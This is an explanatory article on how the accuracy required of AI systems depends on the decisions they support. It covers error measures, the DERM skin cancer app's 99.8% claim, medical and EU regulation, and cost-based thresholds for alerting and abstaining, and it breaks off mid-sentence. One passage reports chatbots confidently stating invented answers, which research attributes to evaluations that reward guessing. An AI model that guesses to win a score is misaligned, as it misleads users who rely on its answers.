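# How accurate AI outputs must be for the decisions they support

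## Outputs, decisions and the ways an answer can be wrong

The accuracy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, at its simplest, the share of its outputs that are correct. People use AI to draft letters, answer customers, find case law, rank job applicants and monitor hospital patients, and the same error rate does very different damage in each job. If one sentence in twenty of a draft email is wrong, the sender fixes it before sending it, but if monitoring software fails to flag one deteriorating patient in twenty, someone may die. How accurate a system must be therefore depends on the decision it supports. Required accuracy is the lowest level of performance at which using a system for a given decision is acceptable.

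The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but it doesn't specify a number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that no uniform number could work, because even choosing what to measure involves judging which errors matter more.

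### Outputs and decisions

An output is whatever the system produces, such as a sentence, a citation, a score or an alert. Producing nothing also counts, since a nurse who sees no alert will usually assume that nothing is wrong. The decision is what somebody then does or doesn't do.

People can easily lose sight of the difference between an output and a decision when software presents its output as a fact. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, tells organisations in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) to record many AI outputs about people as "statistically informed guesses", and to consider what happens to a person if the guess is wrong. One of its examples is software that filters CVs. If the filter lets through an unqualified applicant, the employer and the applicant waste some time on an interview. If it rejects a qualified one, that person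 loses a chance at a job, and the employer will probably never find out. In both cases the output is a single wrong label, and the harm comes from what the recruiter does with it.

### Counting errors in 1,000 cases

Most of the vocabulary for errors comes from medicine and statistics, and one invented example is enough to define it. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are developing a dangerous infection, and software either raises an alert for each patient or does not.

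| | Has the infection | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 10 infected patients without an alert are misses, or false negatives. The 95 alerts for patients without the infection are false alarms, or false positives. The base rate is how common the condition is among the cases the system sees, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

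Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of real cases that the system catches (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the system does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value, called precision in machine learning, is the share of alerts that are right (40 of 135, or about 30%).

The software handles nine out of ten uninfected patients correctly, but a nurse who answers an alert will find an infection only three times in ten. Uninfected patients outnumber infected ones by 19 to 1, so the tenth of uninfected patients who trigger false alerts outnumber the four fifths of infected patients who trigger correct ones. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used on a ward where 1% of patients have the infection, 1,000 patients would produce 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, a positive predictive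 value of about 7%. On a ward where 20% have it, the positive predictive value would be 67%. A buyer who knows only the sensitivity and specificity therefore can't tell what share of alerts will be false.

Overall accuracy is the share of all patients the software classified correctly, which here is 40 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. A program that never raises an alert would score 95%, because it would be right about all 950 uninfected patients, but it would find no infected ones. The ICO gives the opposite example. If 90% of the email reaching an inbox is spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine message. Overall accuracy also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, though few hospitals would.

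Calibration also matters when a system gives a probability instead of a yes or no. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibration helps people set a decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. Suppose the software had given a risk of 30% to each of the 135 patients with an alert and 1% to each of the others. The true shares are 40 in 135 (30%) and 10 in 865 (1.2%), so the software would be well calibrated. If it had given 90% to every patient with an alert, the table would be the same, but a doctor who trusted that number would start treatment far too readily. Good calibration alone is not enough. A program that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 5% would be perfectly calibrated over the whole group but would not help anyone choose whom to examine.

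All these measures depend on somebody eventually learning which patients had the infection. Doctors can compare the software's answers about tumours with known outcomes. But when the question is whether a social media post is offensive, there may be no fact to compare the answer with, only the labels that a group of people chose. The ICO warns that a high accuracy score then shows only that the software agrees with the average labeller.

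### The app with "99.8% accuracy"

*AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (Associated Press, 2025) describes DERM, a system from the British company Skin Analytics that analyses photographs of moles and other marks on the skin. Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) use it to sort patients whose family doctors suspect skin cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open their paper with the 99.8% claim. Melanoma, the skin cancer that does most harm when doctors overlook it, is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. In a group where 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, that program would be right exactly 99.8% of the time.

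The point about rare conditions is right, but the advertised 99.8% is DERM's negative predictive value, the share of its "not melanoma" answers that were right, rather than its overall accuracy. The figure comes from NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper covering 33,693 skin lesions that DERM had assessed. DERM labelled 776 melanomas correctly and missed 59. It gave 5,973 false alarms and correctly ruled out melanoma in the other 26,885 lesions, so 26,885 of its 26,944 "not melanoma" answers were right.

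Other measures from the same counts give very different figures. Sensitivity was 92.9% and specificity 81.8%. Only about 11.5% of the lesions that DERM marked as melanoma were melanoma. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, works out at about 82%. Since 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas, a program that always answered "no" would have scored 97.5%, about 15 percentage points more than DERM, while missing all 835 melanomas. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, and DERM's lower score on it is not a reason to reject DERM.

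Negative predictive value does fit the decision, which is whether to send a patient home without seeing a dermatologist. But it, too, means little without the base rate. A program that always answers "no" has a negative predictive value of 97.5% in this group, so the baseline for comparison is 97.5%, not zero. The difference is clearer in the number of melanomas among every 1,000 lesions cleared, which is about 25 for the program that always answers "no" and about 2 for DERM. This is a large improvement, though the rise from 97.5% to 99.8% makes it look smaller than it is. The white paper proposes 99% as a sensible safety target for systems of this kind, but a program that always answers "no" would meet it in any group where fewer than 1 lesion in 100 is a melanoma. NHS England acknowledges that negative predictive value rises as a condition gets rarer, and treats the target as a starting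 point.

The headline also referred to ruling out "cancer", whereas the figure covers only melanoma. Skin cancer as a whole is more common. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, reports in *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* that about 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer. Skin Analytics' *Patient Information* page correctly gives 99.8% as how often DERM is right when it finds no melanoma, but just above that it uses "accuracy" for the share of skin cancers that DERM identifies. The company's newer figures for melanoma, in *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, are reported separately as a negative predictive value of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 97%. The negative predictive value is what a patient wants to know after a "no melanoma" result, while a health service needs the sensitivity to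 know what share of melanomas DERM will miss.

A wrong output can still lead to the right decision, as it did for 19 of the 59 misses. DERM had marked these as some other suspicious growth, so a dermatologist would look at them anyway. DERM did not flag the other 40 for review, and these are the ones that would matter if the app worked alone.

### True, supported, useful

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text, and evaluators have to decide what would make a paragraph correct before they can count it as a hit or a miss.

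The best-known failure is hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the word for plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, and they partly blame tests that reward guessing. They asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered with a statistical-sounding phrase, Claude with an investment fund and DeepSeek with a group-buying scheme, all of them wrong. The chatbots could have abstained, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know", or they could have asked for more context.

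A common remedy is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and gives them to the model to answer from and cite. This makes answers easier to check, though Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that it does not necessarily stop hallucination. Retrieval also adds a new kind of error, because the citation can be wrong as well as the statement.

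Whether a statement is true is a separate question from whether a source supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests for support by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. The source need not contain the statement word for word. If an encyclopedia gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. The paper deliberately leaves truth out of the test and treats the quality of the source as a separate matter.

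An answer can be correct even when the sources it cites don't support it. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites two documents, one of which only praises Berlin's nightlife. The Miami Herald has called correct answers "ungrounded" when their links do not fully support them. The bad citation doesn't matter to someone who only wanted to know the capital, but it does matter to a student who copies it into an essay.

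A false answer that its source supports is the more dangerous kind, because checking the citation will not expose the error. Soon after Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results in May 2024, one of them told a reporter that "Eating the right rocks can be good for you". Fortune (2024) reported that the advice "apparently" came from a satirical article in *The Onion*. In its post *AI Overviews*, Google also used a question about eating rocks to illustrate its trouble with satire. If *The Onion* was the source, the summary passes the "according to" test even though the advice is false.

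An answer's usefulness depends on the decision it supports. Suppose movers want to know whether a lift can carry a 900-kilogram safe, and the model's answer, which cites the inspection certificate, is that an engineer last inspected the lift in March. This is true and supported by the certificate, but the movers still don't know whether to load the safe. Now suppose the plate in the lift gives a limit of 800 kilograms and the model's answer is 750. That figure is false, but the movers will still rightly take the safe apart or find a crane. If the model's answer is 1,000, they may load it. Kalai and colleagues make a similar comparison, in which a made-up lift capacity is worse than a made-up acronym, and overstating the limit is worse than a small slip in helping a student revise.

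### Four errors and the decisions they mislead

Four kinds of error cause much of the harm when people rely on these systems, and each affects a different decision. Invented policy text is a rule that a chatbot states but the organisation never wrote, and a customer relies on it when deciding whether to buy, cancel or claim. An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not back the claim, and misleads a lawyer, researcher or doctor who is deciding whether to rely on that claim. A fabricated citation is easier to catch, because a search will not find the source. A wrong score rates a person or case too high or too low, so an official, teacher or lender investigates, passes or refuses the wrong one. A missed alert is a warning that should have appeared but did not, so a nurse or engineer decides to do nothing and has no text, reference or number on the screen that might make them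 doubt that decision.

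## What makes one decision need more accuracy than another

The accuracy a decision needs depends mostly on six features: how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, whether anyone would notice it, who is harmed, how many decisions the system handles, and how much of each decision the output determines. These features often occur together. An error in a hospital, for example, is often severe, permanent and hard to spot, so it is difficult to tell which feature makes high accuracy necessary. Comparing cases that differ in only one feature makes its effect easier to see.

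### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest factor is severity: a decision needs more accuracy when an error would do more harm. Suppose a firm's software reads and pays invoices, and it misplaces a decimal point. It might pay a supplier £400 instead of £40, or £400,000 instead of £40,000. Either way, the supplier notices at once and returns the money within a week. The smaller error takes a phone call to sort out, but the larger one may leave the firm unable to pay its staff that Friday. The firm could reasonably let the software pay small invoices at an error rate it would not accept for large ones.

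A decision needs less accuracy when its errors can be undone. For example, software that clears duplicate photographs from a phone may sometimes pick one that has no duplicate. The owner can get that photograph back if the software moves its picks to a bin that empties after 30 days, but not if it deletes them immediately, so the version that deletes immediately needs to be far more accurate. Adding a bin is also much easier than removing the last few errors from a model. But being able to undo an error helps little if nobody notices it, and the bin only helps an owner who looks in it within 30 days.

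*Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), describes software that searches health records for signs of prediabetes. A clinician reviews the patients it flags but never hears about those below its threshold, so nobody notices the people it misses. If the software instead listed every patient with a score, it would miss the same people, but the clinician would have some chance of spotting one. The version that shows only flagged patients therefore needs a higher sensitivity. False alarms don't create the same difference, because the clinician sees all of them with either version. IMDRF still considers the overall risk fairly low, since prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it.

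It is less clear whether the accuracy requirement should depend on who bears the cost of an error. Suppose route-planning software sends a van on a half-hour detour. One courier company pays its drivers by the hour and absorbs the loss, while another pays by the parcel, so the driver absorbs it. Judged by total cost alone, both companies need the same accuracy, because the same half-hour is lost. But the drivers at the second company did not choose the software and may be less able to afford its mistakes. The company also has little reason to fix errors that cost it nothing. This last point is probably the stronger argument for a requirement set from outside the company, because it gives a reason to expect the errors to continue.

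A system that makes more decisions does not necessarily need to be more accurate, because its benefits grow along with its errors. If a system makes one serious error in every 1,000 decisions, a clinic that uses it 2,000 times a year will see about 2 errors, and a national service that uses it 2 million times will see about 2,000. The benefits also grow a thousandfold, so if the system was worth using for each patient in the clinic, it may well be worth using for each patient in the country.

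A larger volume of decisions requires greater accuracy when other things, such as the capacity to correct errors, don't grow with it. An appeals office that can correct 500 errors a year can handle 2 but not 2,000. Errors can also occur together. Forty clerks will misread different forms for different reasons, whereas one program may misread every form of a certain kind in every office on the same morning. The error rate for the year can be low even if many errors happen on one day.

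The last feature is how much of the decision the output settles. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) places software that analyses a skin lesion and reports whether it is malignant in its highest risk category. Software that supplies pictures and growth measurements to a clinician, who then makes the diagnosis, is one category lower. The disease is the same, but in the second case the clinician has other information and can disagree.

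Whether patients have an alternative matters for treatment too. IMDRF's 2025 document compares two uses of software that relieves pain. Cancer patients use it alongside prescribed painkillers, while osteoarthritis patients use it because they cannot take other pain relief. The document suggests that the second use could carry more risk, even though osteoarthritis sounds less serious than cancer, because those patients have nothing else if the software fails.

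An organisation then has to combine these features into one judgement. Averaging them would be a mistake, because several harmless features could hide one that kills people. In *Threshold assessment outcome*, the Australian government tells officials that if even one risk is medium or higher, they must complete a full assessment, narrow the project until the risk is low, or drop it. Similarly, the forum puts software for several conditions in the category of the most serious one. The drawback is that a project with one moderate risk gets the same treatment as a project with six.

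### Six types of decision

A decision type is a group of decisions that are alike in the consequences of an error, whether the error can be undone, and who is likely to notice it. The same accuracy requirement can reasonably apply to every decision of a given type.

| Decision type | Worst likely error | Chance of catching or undoing it | Error that matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | A false statement goes out under the sender's name | Good, if the sender reads the draft | Adding something false, more than leaving something out |
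| Informing a customer | The customer pays or misses a deadline because of a rule that does not exist | Poor until the customer has acted | A confident wrong answer, more than "I don't know" |
| Preparing a legal filing | The argument rests on a case that does not exist or does not support it | Fair, but the opponent or the judge may be the one who finds it | Keeping a bad citation, more than dropping a good one |
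| Deciding benefit eligibility | An eligible family loses its income | The family notices at once but may wait months for an appeal | Wrongly refusing, more than wrongly paying |
| Raising a clinical alert | A patient deteriorates and nobody comes | Poor, since a missing alert looks like good news | A miss, unless false alarms are so common that staff ignore them |
| Triggering an emergency shutdown | A machine keeps running with someone caught in it | Almost none in the time available | Failing to stop, more than stopping needlessly |

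Some entries in the last column are open to dispute. A finance ministry might consider wrongful payments the worse error in benefit decisions, especially if it rarely recovers the money. The shutdown entry fits a factory press, which is safe when it stops, but not an aircraft engine, where a needless shutdown in flight may be more dangerous than a slightly late one. Judging which error is worse requires knowing what happens both when the system acts and when it doesn't.

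A single product can also support several types of decision. If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong closing time, a customer may waste a journey. If it wrongly says that a £2,000 sofa can be returned, a customer may buy the sofa because of that. An average error rate combines both kinds of mistake, so thousands of correct answers to easy questions about opening hours can hide errors about refunds.

People who use AI also seem to want more accuracy when the stakes are higher, at least in survey answers. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 survey of 300 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Of the 170 who answered both questions about accuracy, 24.1% said it was "extremely important" that AI tools be accurate at work, compared with 8.8% for private life. The shares who answered either "very important"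 or "extremely important" were 67.0% for work and 32.9% for private life. Twenty-nine people gave the top rating to work but not to private life, while 3 did the reverse.

The survey provides little evidence of how much accuracy people need, because it recorded stated preferences and did not measure the tools' error rates or the error rates people would tolerate. It also did not define "accurate", so two people who both answered "extremely important" might accept one error in ten and one in a thousand. The split between work and private life also matches high and low stakes only roughly. Someone who asks a chatbot at home about mixing two medicines faces a more serious decision than someone who uses one at work to tidy up meeting notes.

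The paper's figures for missing answers are also inconsistent. It reports that 14.0% of respondents skipped the question about work and 14.3% skipped the one about private life, so at most 28.3% could have skipped one or both, but it puts that share at 43.3%.

People who relied more heavily on AI at work were less likely to ask for more accuracy at work than in private life. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that heavy users may be comfortable with occasional errors. But the same pattern would appear if heavy users wanted high accuracy in both settings, since they would then rate the two equally.

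### Official schemes that grade by stakes

Medical regulators have the most developed system for grading software by what depends on it. The forum's 2014 document sorts medical software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), using two of the features above.

| What the output does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
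| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Software "treats or diagnoses" if its output leads to action immediately or soon. It "drives" management if it helps with a diagnosis or treatment, or guides the next step, as triage software does. It "informs" if its output won't lead to action soon. A condition is critical if accurate or prompt action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious condition there is usually more time, and IMDRF notes that this gives the user a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. Software that reads brain scans to tell a bleed from a clot in stroke patients is in category IV. Software that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat is in category II, and software that stores blood pressure readings for later review is in category I.

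The software's place in the grid also depends partly on who uses it. If lay people use it for a serious condition without specialist support, the forum treats the condition as critical.

The grid has limits as a guide to accuracy. It ranks software but doesn't give an error rate for any category, and it largely ignores how many patients the software will affect, except where there is a threat to public health. It also relies on the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for. A company that describes its skin software as an aid to diagnosis gets a lower category than one that says its software diagnoses, even if busy clinicians follow both every time. The software described as an aid is less risky only if clinicians use their own judgement.

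The forum's 2025 document supplements the grid without replacing it. Its most useful addition is a finer scale of autonomy, which runs from software whose output clinicians merely consider, through software that acts under the supervision of somebody who can stop it, to software that acts with no user involved. The scale also includes "conditionally" autonomous software, which acts alone only for certain results, for instance by filtering out normal findings and sending abnormal ones to a clinician. DERM, the skin cancer system, works like this when it clears a lesion without a dermatologist. Such a system can produce quite a few false alarms, because a clinician will review them, but it needs to be more accurate at catching abnormal findings, because nobody will review the ones it misses.

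IMDRF also advises manufacturers to judge the risk before counting any safeguards. Experts do not agree on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, so IMDRF suggests that manufacturers can assume it will fail and work out the consequences. This works for sorting software into categories because it stops a company from arguing that harm is too unlikely to matter. Deciding whether a particular system is accurate enough requires the probability of an error, which this method does not estimate.

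The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reproduces the forum's grid on its website, in *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, but has proposed a separate scheme for drugs. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers the AI models that companies use to produce evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. According to the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the scheme has seven steps, which begin with defining the question and the model's role in answering it. The risk of relying on a model depends on model influence, which is how much its output contributes compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how significant the harm would be if the decision were wrong.

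Suppose a company running a drug trial uses a model to predict which volunteers are likely to suffer liver damage. If the company also gives every volunteer a weekly blood test, the model's influence is low, because the tests will probably reveal a case that the model misses. Its influence is high if the company tests only the volunteers the model flags. The consequence of missing liver damage is equally serious in both trials. The company could therefore lower the accuracy the model needs by paying for more blood tests.

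The FDA issued this guidance as a draft in January 2025, and an official listing still labelled it a draft in July 2026. But Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, describes it as a framework that the agency will expect companies to apply. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, reports that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, including a risk-based approach. Further progress is harder to predict. The FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes doubts about who now leads its AI work.

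Researchers do not seem to have widely adopted this kind of grading. In *How accurate do you want it?*, Sternini, Ravizza and Cabitza (2020) proposed requiring higher accuracy from medical AI for more serious conditions, and checked whether 59 published papers already followed that pattern. Average sensitivity rose with the stakes, from 75% for psoriasis to 81% for knee osteoarthritis, 87% for breast cancer and 93% for influenza outbreaks. But overall accuracy fell from 86% for psoriasis to 76% for breast cancer, then rose to 87% for influenza.

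Sternini and colleagues think developers favoured sensitivity where a miss would do more harm. That is plausible, but the averages come from different tasks and data, and only seven of the papers were about psoriasis. Their percentages for each condition also imply that only 13 of the 59 papers stated what accuracy the system needed, beyond comparing it with similar systems.

### "An appropriate level of accuracy"

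Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets an accuracy requirement that high-risk systems must meet throughout their lifecycle. It covers high-risk systems in schools, policing and public services as well as medicine. The European Commission says "accuracy" here means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, rather than the percentage of correct answers. Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, must document and justify the measures of accuracy they used, and report the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases providers assess their own compliance, but some products, including many medical devices, must be assessed by an outside body.

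A European standard, prEN 18229-2, will supply some of the detail. It was still "under drafting" in January 2026. Companies won't have to use it, but once the EU officially adopts it, the law will presume that those who follow it comply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to choose, measure and document accuracy, and to leave the acceptable level to each provider.

The same paper gives August 2027 as the date from which authorities may impose fines of up to €15 million. That date needs checking against the current text of the Act, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Under the proposal, they could start as late as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

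British data-protection law also leaves the required level of accuracy open. The Information Commissioner's Office tells organisations that a system which draws conclusions about people must be "sufficiently statistically accurate for your purposes". Because accuracy can decline as the population changes, it says they should also check the system after launch, and more often the more harm a wrong output could do.

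Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices, none purely technical, that providers must make before they can say whether a system meets such a requirement. The first is what to measure. A provider might decide that one missed melanoma counts as much as some number of false alarms, and build that number into the score. The paper points out that this assumes one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some philosophers reject. The objection is serious, but a hospital that refuses to name a number still accepts some misses in return for fewer false alarms, wherever it sets the software's threshold.

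The second choice is how to balance several measures. Developers often combine sensitivity and positive predictive value into one figure, the F-score, with a setting that gives more weight to one or the other. The setting's effect is not proportional, so an inspector who sees only the final score will struggle to tell what the developer prioritized. Reporting the two measures separately is clearer, though someone must then decide how high each has to be.

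The third choice is which cases to test on. A developer may want the test set to match the patient population by sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once, but that takes a very large collection of images. Many settle for matching each property separately. The set can then contain the right number of women and the right number of black patients but very few black women, and poor performance on them may go unnoticed.

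The fourth choice is the acceptance threshold, the level the system must reach to pass. The provider must decide whether the system has to reach it on average or for every group of patients, and how much to allow for uncertainty in the measurement.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reject a uniform threshold because each of these choices depends on the use. They add that high-risk uses vary widely and that scientists do not generally agree on acceptable error rates across fields. This is a convincing argument against one number for everything from exam marking to MRI scanners, but a weaker one against a number for one narrow decision type, such as clearing skin lesions in patients whom family doctors have referred urgently. NHS England has proposed such a target, although it would also need to fix the base rate for the target to mean much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards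 for particular tasks will settle such questions, mainly because European standards bodies tend to avoid hard value judgements. But that is a reason to give the job to another body, such as a health ministry or a medical regulator.

### Better than whom?

Many people would first ask whether the system does the job as well as a person. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that people differ in skill, so the answer depends on which person.

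Software should be compared with the best doctor only for patients who would otherwise see that doctor. Suppose five doctors share a clinic and catch 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of melanomas, an average of 85%. Software catches 88%, with the same number of false alarms as each doctor. If the clinic assigns patients at random, replacing the doctors with the software would find more melanomas. If the clinic instead waited until the software matched the best doctor, most patients would meanwhile see a doctor who catches fewer melanomas than the software.

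Comparison is also harder with more than one measure. If the software caught more melanomas than a doctor but raised more false alarms, whether it was better would depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Sometimes there is no comparison at all. Only 13 of the 59 papers that Sternini and colleagues reviewed compared the AI with people, and none of the influenza papers did, because individual doctors don't normally spot outbreaks.

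The FDA is considering a standard based on human performance for medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach as "competency-based", a term also used in training doctors. Some legal experts object because they question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

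A better starting point is what would happen to these patients without the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if a general practitioner (GP) notices something suspicious. They argue that if the software replaces the dermatologists, it must outperform them. If it only supplements the GP's examination of everyone else, a lower standard may be enough.

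Software that is only as accurate as a dermatologist could still help patients if it can assess them this week and the dermatologist has a four-month waiting list. Software that supplements a GP's judgment is harmless only if the GP doesn't rely on it. A GP who was about to refer a patient may decide not to when the software displays "benign", which leaves the patient worse off than without the software. A lower standard of accuracy is safe for such software if it can add referrals but never cancel one.

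There are good arguments for holding software to a higher standard than people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention that its decisions can be hard to contest and that it may be biased. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis and get a second opinion from another doctor, but a second clinic may run the same software and repeat the same mistake. This is a reason for caution even when the software's error rate equals a doctor's.

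Lower accuracy is easiest to justify when an error does little harm or when the alternative is no care. If software only decides the order in which a dermatologist sees patients, and the dermatologist will see all of them within days, a wrong output causes a short delay. In a district with no dermatologist, software that is worse than a specialist may still find cancers that would otherwise go undetected. But this second argument is easy to abuse, because a health service that buys the software may feel less pressure to hire a dermatologist.

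Some decisions need an absolute limit on harm, regardless of how well people made them before. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that when a procedure is entirely new, the people responsible must judge directly whether its possible harms are acceptable. A limit also helps when the existing procedure is bad. If a benefits office refuses one eligible family in five, software that refuses one in six is an improvement, but few people would call it accurate enough.

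The two yardsticks can then conflict. The limit rules out the software, so the office goes on refusing one family in five. The office could use the software for now and have staff review every refusal, which would help families immediately without making one in six the new standard.

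## Turning the cost of errors into a probability threshold

Once an organisation has decided how much worse one error is than another, it can calculate the probability threshold for acting. The calculation takes only school algebra, and most of the disagreement is about how to weigh the errors.

### When to raise an alert

Suppose the hospital's infection software gives each patient a probability p of having the infection. If it raises an alert, there is a 1 − p chance that the alert is false, so the expected cost of alerting (the average over many patients with the same p) is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it stays silent, there is a chance p that it misses an infection, so the expected cost of silence is p × C(miss). Alerting is cheaper when

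(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

and solving for p gives the rule. Alert when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At exactly that probability, the hospital gets 20 false alarms for every infection it finds, and those false alarms together cost as much as one miss. The costs need not be in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold the same.

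*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a student who has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the student's chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9.1%.

With a threshold that low, most of the students who get support may not have needed it. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably genuine. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, while approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if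 the chance of fraud is above about 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. The bank therefore needs a different threshold for each size of payment, even if it uses a single fraud model.

A miss does only as much harm as acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the whole harm of the disease. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten but gives 1% of patients a side effect as bad as a heart attack. The drug is worth giving only to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at that risk it prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients, the same share that it harms. If it prevented one heart attack in five, the threshold would fall to 5%. By the same reasoning, if no nurse is free to answer an alert, missing an infection does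 hardly more harm than flagging it.

### When to answer

A chatbot has a similar choice between answering a question and abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and silence earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L, which is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the marks, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Language models may not follow these thresholds in practice.

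Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should "reject" an input, meaning decline to classify it. In the cost-based version, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) credits to Chow, the system rejects an input when the expected cost of its best answer is higher than the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is above 1 − c. For a yes-or-no question with c at 0.2, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) has the system answer "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, answer "no" if it is below 20%, and give no answer in between.

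Chow's version includes a penalty for declining to answer, which the points version leaves out. Someone whose child has just swallowed a cleaning product may be much worse off with "I don't know" than with a good guess. If declining loses S points, the threshold for answering falls to (L − S) / (1 + L). With penalties of 3 for a wrong answer and 1 for declining, it falls from 75% to 50%.

The threshold for an alert falls as misses become more harmful, because the worse mistake is staying silent when a patient has an infection. For a chatbot that might invent a refund policy, the worse mistake is speaking, so the threshold for an answer rises as false statements become more harmful.

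Both can apply to the same question. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and false reassurance is 20 times as bad as a needless warning. The chatbot should warn the customer if the chance of a dangerous interaction is above 4.8%, and say "safe" only if it is more than 95.2% sure. If a developer told the chatbot to answer only when certain, that would prevent some false reassurance but also most of the warnings.

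### From one case to a whole system

The 75% threshold applies to each answer, so a system can be more than 75% accurate overall and still lose points by answering questions it should skip. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 point for each right answer, loses 3 for each wrong one, and gets 0 for each question it skips. Out of 1,000 questions, it has a 95% chance of being right on 600 and a 60% chance on the other 400. If it answers everything, it gets 810 right and 190 wrong, which is 81% accuracy and a score of 240. If it answers only the 600 easier questions, it gets 570 right and 30 wrong and scores 480.

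*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) shows that a system's score is positive only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds the threshold. A chatbot that always abstains scores zero, so in this example the threshold of 75% is the required accuracy if the alternative is no answer. If the alternative is a clerk who would score 300, the chatbot that answers everything isn't good enough, even though 81% of its answers are right.

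For alerts, the usual measure of a whole system is net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced for medical prediction models:

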